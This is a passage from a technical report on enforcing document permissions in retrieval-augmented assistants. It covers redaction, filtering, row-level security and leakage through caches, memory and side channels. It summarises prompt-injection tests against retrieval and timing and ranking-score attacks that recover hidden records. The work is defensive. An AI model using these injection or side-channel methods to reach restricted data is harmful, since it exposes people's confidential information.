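1. During indexing, it attaches each rule to the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the rule's.
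2. After a search, it gathers the rules attached to the retrieved chunks and keeps the highest-ranked ones.
3. A language model applies those rules to the text. Its prompt does not include the user's question, so an instruction in the question can't turn off the redaction.
4. The answering model receives the question and the redacted text.

The researchers tried two ways of redacting. Extraction replaces the sensitive words with a placeholder, while rephrasing rewrites the passage without them. They compared both with a single prompt containing the rules, the full text and the question. The privacy score is the average share of relevant rules that an answer complied with. Completeness measures how much of the permitted information the answer included.

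| Method | Privacy, ordinary questions | Privacy, prompt injection | Completeness, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the answering prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rephrasing first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Extraction first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Extraction raised the privacy score under attack by 58 percentage points but reduced completeness. Even without an attack, answers still broke 17% of the relevant rules. The scoring relied on matching particular words, so it could also have missed secrets the model had paraphrased. The test used 20 invented articles and two small models, and assumed that the documents contained no malicious instructions.

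Redacted text can still reveal hidden information because the search runs on the original text. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of police records with a rule to hide the names of minor offenders. If someone asks what offence John Doe committed, the system may find his record and answer that a man did not pay for parking. The user can then infer that the man is John Doe, even though the answer omits his name.

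Splitting is safer than redaction for the planning report because the job cuts fill one clear passage and a person can check the result. Redaction is more useful for details scattered through many files. The company would also have to vary the redaction rules by reader, so that personnel staff receive the full text.

### Permissions that are too broad

Neither copied permissions nor live checks protect a document if its access control list (ACL) lets too many people read it. For example, a manager may have saved a copy of a confidential memo years ago on a site open to all staff. If the system showed that copy to an engineer who shouldn't see the memo, a leakage test based on the ACL would count the result as correct.

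*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports on this problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files. In the TikTok sketch, an employee asks for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job will end in February. Copilot is designed to show people only files they already have permission to view, but after years of open sites, public links and unreviewed groups, that can include a very large number of files. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access.

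Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies have not checked for such files. Both sponsors, Syskit and CoreView, sell tools for managing permissions, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is widespread.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a Syskit survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% had completed a thorough permissions review before introducing an AI tool. SharePoint sites were open to all staff at 41%, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". These last two figures may include deliberate sharing, such as a handbook meant for all staff. More worryingly, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour.

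CoreView found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over security concerns. Of those, 73% worried that it would expose confidential internal information, according to Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. That is about half of all the organisations surveyed. The survey did not measure how often Copilot exposed such information.

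Files that were shared too widely in the past are a bigger problem with an assistant because finding them used to take effort. The engineer would have had to guess that a copy of the memo existed, find the right site and open files with unhelpful names. The copy's 20 chunks would be only about 1% of what the engineer is allowed to read, but they would be the closest match to a question about severance, so the assistant could retrieve them even if the engineer wasn't looking for a secret.

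#### Finding and repairing oversharing

A review can start with files that are both sensitive and widely available. In November 2026, Microsoft described an administrative assistant that lists overshared SharePoint sites in order of priority, shows who has access to what, and identifies sites that are inactive or have no owner. Reviewers could also sign in with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask the company's own assistant about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases. Any file that should be restricted but turns up in the answers needs attention, even if its ACL allows the access.

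Someone who knows the material then has to decide who needs it. For the memo, the manager could delete the stray copy, or move it to the restructuring folder and remove any sharing links. A site full of sensitive files needs a smaller group of readers and an owner who will review that group when people change jobs. If nobody knows who owns a site, the company can exclude it from the assistant until someone takes responsibility.

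The index also needs the corrected permissions. Removing "all staff" from a SharePoint site changes the permissions its files inherit, but Azure's indexer does not detect such changes by itself. Until an administrator requests a permissions refresh, the engineer can still get the memo from the assistant, even though he or she can no longer open it in SharePoint.

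## Applying permissions during the search

The software has to compare the engineer's verified identity with the record of who may read each document. It can do this by keeping separate indexes, restricting what the search ranks, removing forbidden results after ranking, or having the database restrict every query. All four methods act before the software assembles the prompt, so each can keep the memo from the model. They differ in how many useful results the engineer gets and in what a programming mistake exposes.

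| Method | What the software does | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Chooses the reader's index and searches only that | Customers or departments that share few documents |
| Pre-filtering | Ranks only the chunks the reader may read | Readers with access to a small part of a large collection |
| Post-filtering | Ranks everything, then drops forbidden results | Readers with access to most of the collection |
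| Row-level security | Gives the reader's identity to the database, which restricts every query | Companies that keep text, embeddings and permissions in one database |

### Separate indexes

A company that serves several customers can build a separate index for each. The software reads the customer's name from the verified token, opens that customer's index and runs an ordinary search. The index contains no other customer's text, so developers don't have to remember to add a filter. The customers can still share one language model, because the model receives only what the search returns.

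Separate indexes take more storage and work when groups share documents. Everyone in the invented company may read the staff handbook, so it needs either a copy in every index or a common index searched alongside the others. If the company has ten project groups and people can belong to any combination of them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of permissions, too many to index separately. With one index per group, the software must run six searches for an employee in six groups and merge the results. Someone must also delete the right copy whenever a group loses access to a document.

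The worst failure is sending one customer's search to another customer's index, because that exposes every document in the index, while a wrong label on a document exposes only that document.

Arceo and Narsing compared separate indexes with a permission filter in their test with nearly identical artificial embeddings. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, was 0.700 for an unfiltered search and 1.000 for both protected methods, so removing other tenants' text moved the right document to the top either way. Precision, here the share of results that were relevant, was 0.433 for the filter and 0.200 for separate indexes. This difference probably isn't a real advantage for the filter. If each question has one correct document and the system returns five, precision is 0.200, and a filter can raise it simply by returning fewer results.

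### Pre-filtering

Pre-filtering keeps one index and limits each search to the chunks the user may read. If every chunk carries its access control list (ACL), the software sends the user's identifier and groups with the question, and the database ranks only chunks whose ACL includes that identifier or one of those groups.

A permission service can supply the restriction instead. In OpenFGA's version, the application asks for every document the engineer may view and passes the identifiers to the vector database as a filter. At 20 chunks per document, the engineer's 2,000 chunks come from 100 documents, which is a manageable list. For an executive who may read 90% of the collection, the application would have to send 4,500 identifiers with every question to exclude 500 documents. OpenFGA therefore recommends this method for people with access to relatively few documents.

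Pre-filtering fails if one search path omits the filter, or if the software treats an empty list of permitted documents as no restriction.

The main benefit of applying permissions during the search is that forbidden chunks can't take places in the results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measured this benefit for agents' stored memories, using 10,000 artificial histories. It compared two designs that checked permissions before ranking with a third that ranked everything with no check. Each returned five items. Checking first raised recall, the share of relevant permitted items that appeared among the five, by 29.8 percentage points, and the advantage grew as the histories included more distracting items.

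The experiment's baseline had no permission check, so the comparison doesn't directly measure post-filtering. But a post-filter that fetched only five items would lose the same places in the results, because it would remove the forbidden items without replacing them. The experiment also ranked items by keywords, so it did not test the problems that vector indexes add.

### Post-filtering

Post-filtering searches first and checks afterwards:

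1. The database ranks the whole collection and returns a list of candidates, longer than the number of chunks needed.
2. The software asks the permission service whether the engineer may view each candidate's document.
3. It removes the chunks that fail.
4. It puts the best ten of the rest into the prompt. If fewer than ten remain, it fetches more candidates or accepts a shorter list.

OpenFGA calls this the most common approach. It is easy to add to an existing system because the vector database needs no permission data. Its drawbacks are the extra checks and the risk of returning too few results.

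#### Post-filtering is not output filtering

The terms "post-filtering" and "output filtering" are easy to confuse because both filters act after the search. Post-filtering removes forbidden chunks before the model receives the prompt, while output filtering examines the model's response after it has read the chunks.

If a post-filter removes the memo from the search results, the assistant can't repeat, paraphrase or summarise it, even if a user tries to trick it into doing so. An output filter leaves the memo in the prompt, so it has to catch all three in the answer.

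A company should therefore ask a supplier who offers "filtering after retrieval" whether it happens before or after the software assembles the prompt.

Post-filtering, which checks permissions after the search, briefly lets forbidden text into the application. Many systems log search results or send them to a second model for reordering, sometimes one run by another company. If the permission check comes after these steps, it keeps the text from the answering model but not from the log or the reordering model. To avoid this, the search can return only document identifiers and scores, and the application can load the text of permitted documents after the check.

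### How many candidates a post-filter needs

Let p be the share of chunks that the reader may read, and suppose for now that permission has nothing to do with relevance. To find k permitted chunks, a post-filter needs on average about

n = k / p

candidates. The chance that n candidates include no permitted chunk is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The engineer is allowed to read 2% of the chunks, so the search must fetch about 10 / 0.02 = 500 candidates to return ten permitted results. If it fetches only ten candidates, the chance that none are permitted is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

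| Share the reader may read | Candidates needed for ten results, on average | Chance that a top-10 search finds nothing permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 11% |
| 2% | 500 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99% |

Fetching 500 candidates produces at least ten permitted chunks only about 54% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires fetching about 780.

OpenFGA suggests fetching two to three times as many candidates as the application needs. That suits someone permitted to read at least a third to a half of the collection. For the engineer, 30 candidates would contain no permitted chunk 55% of the time. The extra checks are manageable because OpenFGA's software sends up to 50 checks in a request and ten requests at once by default, so it can check 500 candidates in a single round.

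However, permission and relevance are usually related. When the engineer asks about a test report, most of the closest chunks are from engineering documents they are allowed to read, so a modest number of candidates is enough. When they ask about severance, many of the closest chunks may be in the restructuring folder, which they are not allowed to read. If 600 of that folder's 3,000 chunks rank above the handbook's page on notice periods, even 500 candidates will include nothing the engineer is allowed to read. The assistant will then report that it found no information, although the handbook has a useful answer.

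#### Why recall fell in Arceo and Narsing's test

Arceo and Narsing measured how a post-filter performed as a collection grew. It fetched 25 candidates to fill five places.

| Chunks in the collection | Recall in the top five | Search time with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 3.9 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 11.4 ms |

In every row, recall equals 100 divided by the number of chunks. This suggests that the result comes from how the artificial data was built, so it may not be evidence that post-filtering breaks down in large collections.

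Suppose a user may read M of the N chunks, scattered at random. The 25 candidates then include 25M/N permitted chunks on average, which fill a fraction 5M/N of the five places, or 100/N if M is 20. Arceo and Narsing do not state M, but their figures fit a tenant who owns about 20 chunks while everyone else's holdings grow. The tenant's share would fall from 20% of the smallest collection to 0.04% of the largest. The fit is imperfect because random scattering would give a recall of about 0.86 at 100 chunks, so the test data was probably more regular.

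Recall depends more on the reader's share of the collection than on the collection's size. If the tenant had owned a third of the chunks at every size, as in the paper's main test with three equal tenants, 25 candidates would have included about eight permitted ones each time, and recall would have stayed high at 50,000 chunks.

If the system fetches five times as many candidates as the engineer needs, it gets 50, of which one is permitted on average. Recall is then about 10%, whether the company has 100,000 chunks or ten million, as long as the engineer is permitted to read 2% of them.

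### Filters and approximate indexes

Pre-filtering should avoid this loss, but many vector databases use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds most of the closest chunks by looking at a small part of the collection instead of comparing the question with every permitted chunk.

A common type of vector index is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World). When the company adds a chunk, the software links it to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one chunk, follows links to chunks closer to the question, and keeps a list of the best it has found. It stops when the neighbours no longer improve the list. It is fast because it skips most of the collection, but it can occasionally miss a close match.

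A permission filter can interact with this index in several ways.

pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, normally applies filters after the index has produced its list of candidates. With the default list of 40, the engineer would get 0.8 permitted chunks on average, and none 45% of the time. This is the same recall problem that post-filtering has, although the search looks like pre-filtering because the developer has written the restriction into the query. Newer versions of pgvector can continue the search until they find enough permitted results or reach a limit.

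**The search follows links only between permitted chunks.** If each chunk links to 32 others and the engineer is allowed to read 2% of them, a chunk has 0.64 permitted neighbours on average, so the search soon runs out of links and may never reach the handbook.

**The search passes through forbidden chunks but returns only permitted ones.** It can still follow routes through forbidden chunks to reach permitted ones, but this takes more steps. The text of the forbidden chunks does not reach the model, but they affect how long the search takes, which can reveal something about them.

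The database skips the approximate index and compares the question with every permitted chunk. For the engineer, this takes 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, and an ordinary processor can do those 2,000 in a few milliseconds. The ranking is exact, and the search misses no permitted chunk.

The last method works best for people with narrow access. For an executive who may read 90,000 chunks, the approximate index is more useful because the filter removes only about one candidate in ten. In a very large collection, readers with intermediate access are harder to serve, because they can read too many chunks for a quick exact search but too few for the approximate index to find reliably. Some databases choose a method for each query by estimating how many chunks will pass the filter.

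Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply permissions during the search, including pgvector, and state that these keep perfect recall at every size. That is true of an exact search over the permitted chunks, but if the index is approximate, the company has to measure recall. A simple test is to run a few hundred questions as readers with narrow, medium and broad access, and compare the results with an exact search of what each person may read.

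### Row-level security

With ordinary pre-filtering, a developer writes the restriction into each query. With row-level security, an administrator attaches a policy to the table of chunks, and the database adds the policy's condition to every query on that table, even if the developer forgot to restrict the query.

In PostgreSQL, the condition for the company's chunks might be:

`USING (readers && current_reader_groups())`

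Here `readers` is the list of users and groups stored with each chunk. The company writes the function `current_reader_groups()`, which returns the verified identifier and groups of the person asking. The `&&` operator tests whether the two lists overlap. For each question, the application opens a session, sets the reader's identity from the token and runs the search. The engineer's query can then return only the 2,000 chunks the engineer is allowed to read, even if it selects the whole table.

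PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level security policies to an account with full administrative rights, or to the table's owner unless an administrator requires it. If the assistant connects through one of those accounts, the policies have no effect, so the company should test them through the account the assistant uses.

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) argue for keeping text, embeddings and permissions together in PostgreSQL. They compared that design with a simulation of a common arrangement in which one system stores the embeddings, another stores the permissions, and the application combines the results. The test used 50,000 documents and 20 tenants.

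In 1,000 queries, the split design leaked in two (0.2%) and the single database in none, a difference that could easily be chance. More importantly, the leaks came from simulated bugs in the application's filter, so the 0.2% rate reflects how the simulation worked and doesn't measure how often real developers make such mistakes.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for row-level security than it first appears. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print filters by tenant with an ordinary condition, although Liu and colleagues cite the experiment as a test of row-level security. A developer could leave that condition out of the next query, despite Budigi and Sirigiri's claim that nobody can forget the filter in this design, and only a policy attached to the table would then protect the other tenants.

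The speed results favoured the single database when queries had restrictions.

| Query | Split design, median | Single database, median |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.92 ms | 0.91 ms |
| With a date filter | 9.63 ms | 0.75 ms |
| With tenant and category filters | 1.77 ms | 0.46 ms |
| With all restrictions | 0.43 ms | 0.25 ms |

Budigi and Sirigiri did not report recall, so a query may have been fast because it returned too few results. They used pgvector 0.6.0, which has no option to continue a search when too few results remain after filtering. If the database used the HNSW index with its default settings, it would retrieve 40 candidates before filtering. With 20 tenants of equal size, about two of those candidates would belong to the tenant being searched, although the query asked for five. Adding a category filter would reduce the average to 0.4. The database may instead have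 found the tenant's documents through an ordinary index and ranked them exactly, which would also be fast but would miss no matching documents, and the reported timings are consistent with either method.

Keeping everything in one database also lets a document and its permissions change in the same transaction. In the split design, the two updates were an average of 3.54 milliseconds apart. A copied SharePoint ACL, however, can lag behind the original by hours, and moving the index into PostgreSQL does not shorten that delay.

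For collections of hundreds of millions of documents, Budigi and Sirigiri suggest keeping recent and popular material in PostgreSQL and older material in a specialised vector database. The policy in PostgreSQL would not cover the vector database, so the company would need to enforce the same permissions there.

### Where the check has to run

A correct filter is of little use if the engineer can bypass it. Arceo and Narsing tested this with a two-by-two design. They varied whether the search included a permission check, and whether the user's application or the server ran the loop of searching, calling tools and asking the model for an answer.

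| What runs the loop | Permission check | Injection probes that retrieved forbidden text, of 90 | Median response time, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's application | No | 72 | 3.6 s |
| User's application | Yes | 0 | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 56 | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0 | 6.4 s |

Without a permission check, moving the loop to the server did little to stop leaks. With the check, nothing leaked wherever the loop ran. The check added about 19 milliseconds, but responses were slightly faster with it only because the outside model's response time varied.

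The two protected arrangements are not equally secure. The test assumed an unaltered application, but the engineer controls the software on their laptop. If the server also offers an unfiltered search, the engineer can change the application to call it, and the leakage rate returns to that of the unprotected system. The 0% result for the application-run loop therefore shows only that the check works when the application uses it.

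Running the whole loop on the server added about three seconds in these tests and halved the number of questions the system could answer at busy times. The search service can provide much of the benefit with less slowdown if it rejects requests that lack a verified token, builds the filter itself and offers applications no unfiltered search. An altered application could then reach only the engineer's 2,000 chunks. Running the loop on the server also protects tool calls and saved conversations, so it is worth the delay where those contain other people's data.

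### Searches that follow links

Some RAG systems store both an index of chunks and a graph of connections between documents, people and projects. They find a few relevant chunks by similarity, then follow links from those chunks to gather related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

It also can let restricted documents bypass a filter that covers only the first search. Suppose the engineer asks what the finance director is working on. The search finds the company's public staff directory, which the engineer may read. The graph links the directory entry to the finance director, the director to the restructuring project, and the project to the severance memo. If the software checks only the first result, it will add the memo to the prompt two or three steps later.

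Scott Thornton's *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (2026) studies this kind of leak. Xu and colleagues describe its defence as a permission check at each hop, meaning each step from one item to the next. For a path from d₀ to dₘ, the rule is

P(u, dᵢ) = permit for every i from 0 to m

where P is the authorisation policy and u is the reader. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a broader version of this demand, which is that a system should evaluate authorisation every time it retrieves data.

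Checking permissions at each hop stops the search at the memo. A single check on the final results would also keep the memo's text out of the prompt, but the search might still pass through the memo to an open document about office leases and return that document only because of the hidden connection. The company may need to restrict links too, since a link between the finance director and a restructuring project reveals that the project exists, even if every document about it is closed.

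Links in an HNSW index only connect texts with similar embeddings, so they carry less information than business relationships do. A vector search can therefore reasonably pass through chunks the user is not allowed to read, but a search of business relationships should not.

Following links also multiplies the effect of wrong labels. If each item connects to 20 others, two steps can reach 400 items from one starting point. If all 400 should be restricted but 5% are mislabelled as open, the search will wrongly allow access to about 20. Liu and colleagues report that defences for these mixed searches remain vulnerable when 5 to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted.

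### Before or after ranking

Designers disagree about whether the main permission check should come before or after ranking. Namboothiri argues for "authorisation-first retrieval", in which permissions define the set of candidates before semantic search begins. *Authorization Before Retrieval* also supports this approach. Liu and colleagues conclude from their review that late checks are much riskier than early ones.

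There are two good reasons to apply permissions during the search rather than afterward. Forbidden chunks can't crowd permitted ones out of the results, and the application never handles forbidden text that a careless log or a misplaced check could expose. If a developer accidentally removes a post-filter, forbidden chunks get through. The same can happen when a pre-filtered search relies on a separate filter setting, but a policy inside the database is harder to remove by accident.

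The main argument for checking permissions after the search is that the check uses current permissions. Corkrean (2026) makes this argument in *Authorization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, written for AuthZed, a company that sells permission systems. The search can apply a quick, rough filter first, then check candidates in bulk against live permissions and stop once it has enough. A live check catches recent revocations and can apply rules that are hard to store on a chunk, such as access that expires at noon or depends on the reader's location.

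Part of the disagreement comes from conflating when the check happens with where the permissions come from. OpenFGA's form of pre-filtering gets the list of documents the engineer can read from a permission service at the time of the question, so it can be as current as a post-filter. A post-filter that reads ACLs copied last night is no fresher than a pre-filter that uses the same copy. Live pre-filtering becomes awkward when a reader can access many documents, which is also when post-filtering loses the fewest results.

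The choice between a pre-filter and a post-filter depends on how much of the collection the reader may access. An engineer who may read only 100 documents should have a pre-filter, because a post-filter would usually return too few results. For an executive who may read 90% of the collection, a post-filter works well because the search needs only about 11 candidates to return ten results.

### Combining the methods

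A company with both kinds of reader can use an early filter to find enough permitted text and a late check to catch recent changes. For the engineer's question, the steps would be:

1. Verify the token and choose the company's own index, if the system also serves other customers.
2. Restrict the search to chunks that the copied permissions allow, with the database enforcing the restriction.
3. Retrieve perhaps 20 candidates instead of ten.
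4. Check each candidate's document against live permissions and drop any that fail.
5. Take the best ten, load their text and assemble the prompt. If fewer than ten remain, continue down the permitted list.

Twenty candidates are enough because nearly all of them should pass the live check. If 2% of the copied permissions are out of date, the check will remove fewer than one candidate on average.

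The early filter can also be approximate. Suppose the chunks carry only department labels, which narrow the collection from 100,000 chunks to 10,000 while keeping all 2,000 that the engineer may read. The permitted share rises from 2% to 20%, so a post-filter needs about 50 candidates instead of 500 to return ten results. OpenFGA can check all 50 in one request.

A rough filter should include too much rather than too little, since the live check can't restore what the search has excluded.

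*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also describes a design that combines partitions, filters on stored labels and a live check after retrieval. The partitions limit the damage if a filter is missing, and the live check limits it if a label is out of date.

The live check can also help the company maintain its index. Each time the check rejects a document that the early filter allowed, the software can record the document's identifier and the time. A few rejections are normal after people change jobs, but a sudden rise suggests that the process that copies permissions has stopped working. An administrator can then repair it before another part of the system relies on the outdated permissions.

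## What can leak when document permissions are correct

If every permission label is right and the search removes every chunk the engineer isn't allowed to read, the severance memo never enters the prompt. It can still affect how long a search takes or how the search ranks other documents. Its contents may also survive in copies that the filter doesn't cover, such as a saved answer. And the engineer may be able to work out a restricted fact from documents they are allowed to read.

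### Hidden data that affects time and ranking

In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied databases that run a query over all the data and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. They tested row-level security in PostgreSQL and its equivalent, document-level security, in the related text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

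The attacker is a legitimate user who can write their own queries but sees only the filtered results. The attacker knows the data's columns and roughly what values to expect, but can't read the storage files or turn off the policy. In the text-search tests, the attacker can also add documents.

#### Response time in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL normally applies its row policy before any condition the user supplies, in case the condition reveals something through, say, an error message. This is slow because it often prevents the database from using an index. For simple comparisons such as "equals" or "greater than", PostgreSQL may therefore find the matching rows first and apply the policy to them afterwards. For a query Q on a table T with policy P,

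total time ≈ time to find Q(T) + time to apply P to Q(T)

Here Q(T) is the set of matching rows before the policy removes any. If a hidden row matches, the database checks it against the policy and discards it, so the empty result comes back slightly later than it would if there were no matching row to check.

Earlier researchers had used this delay to test guesses one at a time. Espiritu and Cash showed that conditions on ranges of values, and on several columns at once, let an attacker recover values nobody had guessed. They tested the attack on an invented hospital database of a million patients, where each doctor could see only the patients of one clinic. It recovered 99.99% of the patients' social security numbers in about two and a half hours. In another test, the attack started with the values known to occur in each column and correctly reassembled all 100,000 rows of a sample in just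 over an hour.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the whole database fitted in memory and the connection was direct. The signal's strength also depended on how the administrator had written the policy. When the policy looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table, one measurement on a quiet server was almost always right. When it read the clinic from a session setting, one measurement was right 73% of the time, and eight repetitions raised that to 96%. The company's own policy calls a function that returns the reader's groups, so its exposure may depend on how that function finds the groups.

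Espiritu and Cash closed the leak by putting the clinic identifier first in each index and rewriting the policy so the database could use it. The search then no longer read other clinics' rows, and the attacker did no better than chance. Either change alone left the leak intact. The method suits a rule such as "same clinic", but the company's rule tests whether two lists of readers overlap, and that test doesn't fit this kind of index.

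#### Ranking scores in text search

Some RAG systems combine vector search with keyword search, which usually gives rare words more weight. In BM25, a standard scoring formula, the weight of a word is

log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch include hidden documents in both counts.

Suppose the company's index holds 5,000 documents, and the restructuring project's code name appears in only one of them, which the engineer may read. The name's weight is 8.11. If the memo also contains the name, the weight falls to 7.60, and the readable document's score for the name drops by about 6%. The engineer can't open the memo, but the lower score indicates that some hidden document mentions the project. *E-MIA* (2026), a paper on attacks that test whether a document is in a collection, points out that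 a document's presence alone can expose sensitive business information.

Earlier attacks could only confirm whole words the attacker had already guessed. Espiritu and Cash found that scores for autocomplete searches also depend on whether any hidden word begins with the letters typed, so an attacker can recover unknown words. Some systems index runs of up to four words to speed up suggestions, and those runs leaked too. In tests on up to 1,000 Enron emails, the attack recovered every indexed run without error. It took less than a minute for one email and six hours for 1,000. From ten emails, the researchers pieced together long passages that had gaps but kept the general meaning.

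The index did not change during these tests, but edits by other users would introduce errors. A search system can remove the signal by using only the documents the reader may see to calculate word counts and look for completions. Giving each customer a separate index also closes the channel between customers. Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to all three projects in January 2026. Elastic called the problem low priority, and the other two acknowledged the report.

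#### What a chat interface exposes

Espiritu and Cash did not test applications that give users only a fixed set of queries. The table compares what their attacks required with what a typical chat assistant offers.

| Ability | Needed for PostgreSQL | Needed for text search | Available through ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set exact conditions on columns | Yes | No | No |
| Time each query closely | Yes | No | Poorly, because the model's reply takes seconds and varies |
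| Search for partial words | No | Yes | Rarely |
| See ranking scores | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Add documents to the index | No | Yes | Often, because staff can save files that the system indexes |
| Send many queries | Yes | Yes | Up to the usage limit |

An ordinary chat assistant therefore hides most of what the attacks need. An assistant that lets the model write its own database queries hides much less, because the user can ask for particular query conditions and the tool may report times or scores. The company can reduce the risk by limiting the model to a few fixed forms of search and returning only text.

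### Copies made from restricted text

A permission filter protects the index, but the assistant creates other copies of what it retrieves. Bodea and colleagues distinguish five kinds of leakage in RAG, four involving data that passes through the system and one involving what users type. A copy that combines several sources should be open only to people who may read all of them:

readers(copy) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

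If everyone may read the handbook and eight people may read the memo, only those eight should see a summary that draws on both.

| Copy | Permission it should inherit | When a reader loses access to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | That of its chunk | Update the chunk's ACL; erase the embedding only if the company deletes the memo |
| Summary | Readers of every source | Block that reader, even if they may still read the other sources |
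| Cached answer | Readers of every chunk behind it | Refuse to reuse it for that reader |
| Conversation history | The participants, while they may read the sources | Leave the affected passages and answers out of later prompts |
| Log | Investigators cleared for the recorded content | Keep the access record, but restrict or delete copied text |
| Long-term memory | The people entitled to the original information | Exclude the item from that reader's next prompt |

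Storing the identifiers of the sources with each copy is safer than storing a fixed list of readers, because the software can then check current permissions on every source before it reuses the copy.

#### Cached answers

To save time and money, some assistants store answers and reuse them for similar questions. Suppose the personnel manager asks about severance and gets a correct answer based on the memo. If the engineer asks a similar question a minute later, a shared cache can return the same answer without running a search, so the search filters can't block it.

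Microsoft's *llm semantic cache lookup policy* recommends separating cached answers by user or group to control this. An example in Microsoft's *azure openai semantic cache lookup policy* separates them by subscription and keeps them for 60 seconds. If the whole company shares one subscription, the engineer and the manager would share a cache. Separating answers by group is also too coarse if the memo's ACL names individuals. The 60-second limit does, however, restrict how long someone can keep receiving an answer after losing access.

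*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) addresses a different problem, cached answers that are wrong or out of date. Before reusing an answer, the proposed system compares the old and new questions, retrieved chunks and document versions, and checks that the new chunks contain most of the answer's words. In a test where documents had changed, an ordinary cache gave wrong answers to 35.0% of questions on one dataset and 51.5% on another. With the checks, those figures fell to 0.0% and 1.5%.

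The checks don't include permissions. If the system searched again under the engineer's permissions, the manager's answer would probably fail the checks because the memo would be missing from the results. But Shah's system also caches search results, and could reuse the manager's chunks for the engineer unless the company separates that cache too. The checks also remove much of the reason for caching, since typical answers took 4 to 7% longer than without a cache.

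Model servers keep their own caches of partly processed text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. *KVShareArena* (2026) warns that these caches may reveal the text to anyone who can read or probe them, and that a faster reply can hint at what another user sent.

#### Conversations and logs

When the personnel manager moves to another job, their old conversations still contain the severance terms. Deleting those messages can't undo what the manager has read, but the assistant shouldn't keep using the messages to write new summaries. Before each new prompt, the application can check the sources behind every earlier message and leave out any passage or answer that depends on a document the manager can no longer open. When someone shares a conversation, the application needs to run the same check against the recipient's permissions.

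Logs are an easily overlooked source of leaks. They often store everyone's questions, retrieved text and answers in one place, so a technician investigating a slow search could find text from a confidential memo they aren't allowed to open. Recording document identifiers instead of text avoids most of this problem and still shows who retrieved what. The questions need protection too, since a request like "Draft redundancy letters for the test team" reveals the planned redundancies without quoting any document.

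#### Long-term memory

Some assistants store facts from one conversation and use them in another. Suppose the finance director tells the personnel manager the severance terms in a private chat that includes the assistant. If the assistant retrieves whatever seems relevant, it could later mention those terms in a group conversation that includes the engineer.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* describes a design that labels each memory with the people present when the assistant recorded it. The software uses the memory only if

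V ⊆ A

where V is everyone in the current conversation and A is an audience authorised for that memory. The engineer isn't in the original audience, so the severance terms stay out of the group conversation. If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public memories.

The software can show a memory derived from several others only to people entitled to see all of them, or it can keep a separate version for each audience. In eight test cases, the first approach, an intersection rule, kept every derived item available to somebody, while a ban on combining sources left none available. An authorised person can widen the audience for an item, but the wider permission doesn't carry over to summaries made from it.

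The test of early permission checks on 10,000 artificial histories used two versions of this design. They assembled 200,000 contexts for the model, none of which contained a forbidden item, and recall was 97.2%. A search that ignored audiences put forbidden items in 82% of its contexts and had a recall of 67.4%. Keeping a separate memory for each conversation was also safe, but it reduced recall to 74.0% because people couldn't use information they had legitimately learned in other conversations. A post-filter that fetched 20 candidates also reached 97.2% recall, since no history contained enough distracting items to crowd out the permitted ones.

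The histories included many items about other people that an assistant could easily leak, so 82% is not an estimate of how often real assistants leak. The zero result follows from the design if the system identifies participants correctly, records the source of each memory and checks every route from memory to the model. The paper describes a way to revoke access but does not test it. It also excludes side channels, and hidden memories can still affect the shared word counts used for ranking, as hidden documents did in Elasticsearch.

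#### Embeddings of deleted documents

When an administrator deletes a document, many vector databases only mark its embedding as deleted. Searches no longer return the document, but the embedding remains on disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado et al., 2026) tests how much text an attacker could reconstruct from such embeddings. The attacker needs access to the raw storage or a backup, which users don't get through the assistant.

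In one study, researchers marked 500 of 5,000 embeddings as deleted in ChromaDB, a vector database, and recovered all 500 from its files. They then used a model trained to turn embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places in 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, and 49.9% of the surnames in 1,000 invented patient records.

The attack hardly worked on real intensive-care notes. Even without any defence, it scored only 0.005 to 0.009 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word order survives and has a maximum of 1. As Liu and colleagues point out, a low score with a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence worked in that test. The notes aren't necessarily safe, however. After further training on medical text and a change to how the model searched for wording, the score rose to 0.232 on the records the researchers retained.

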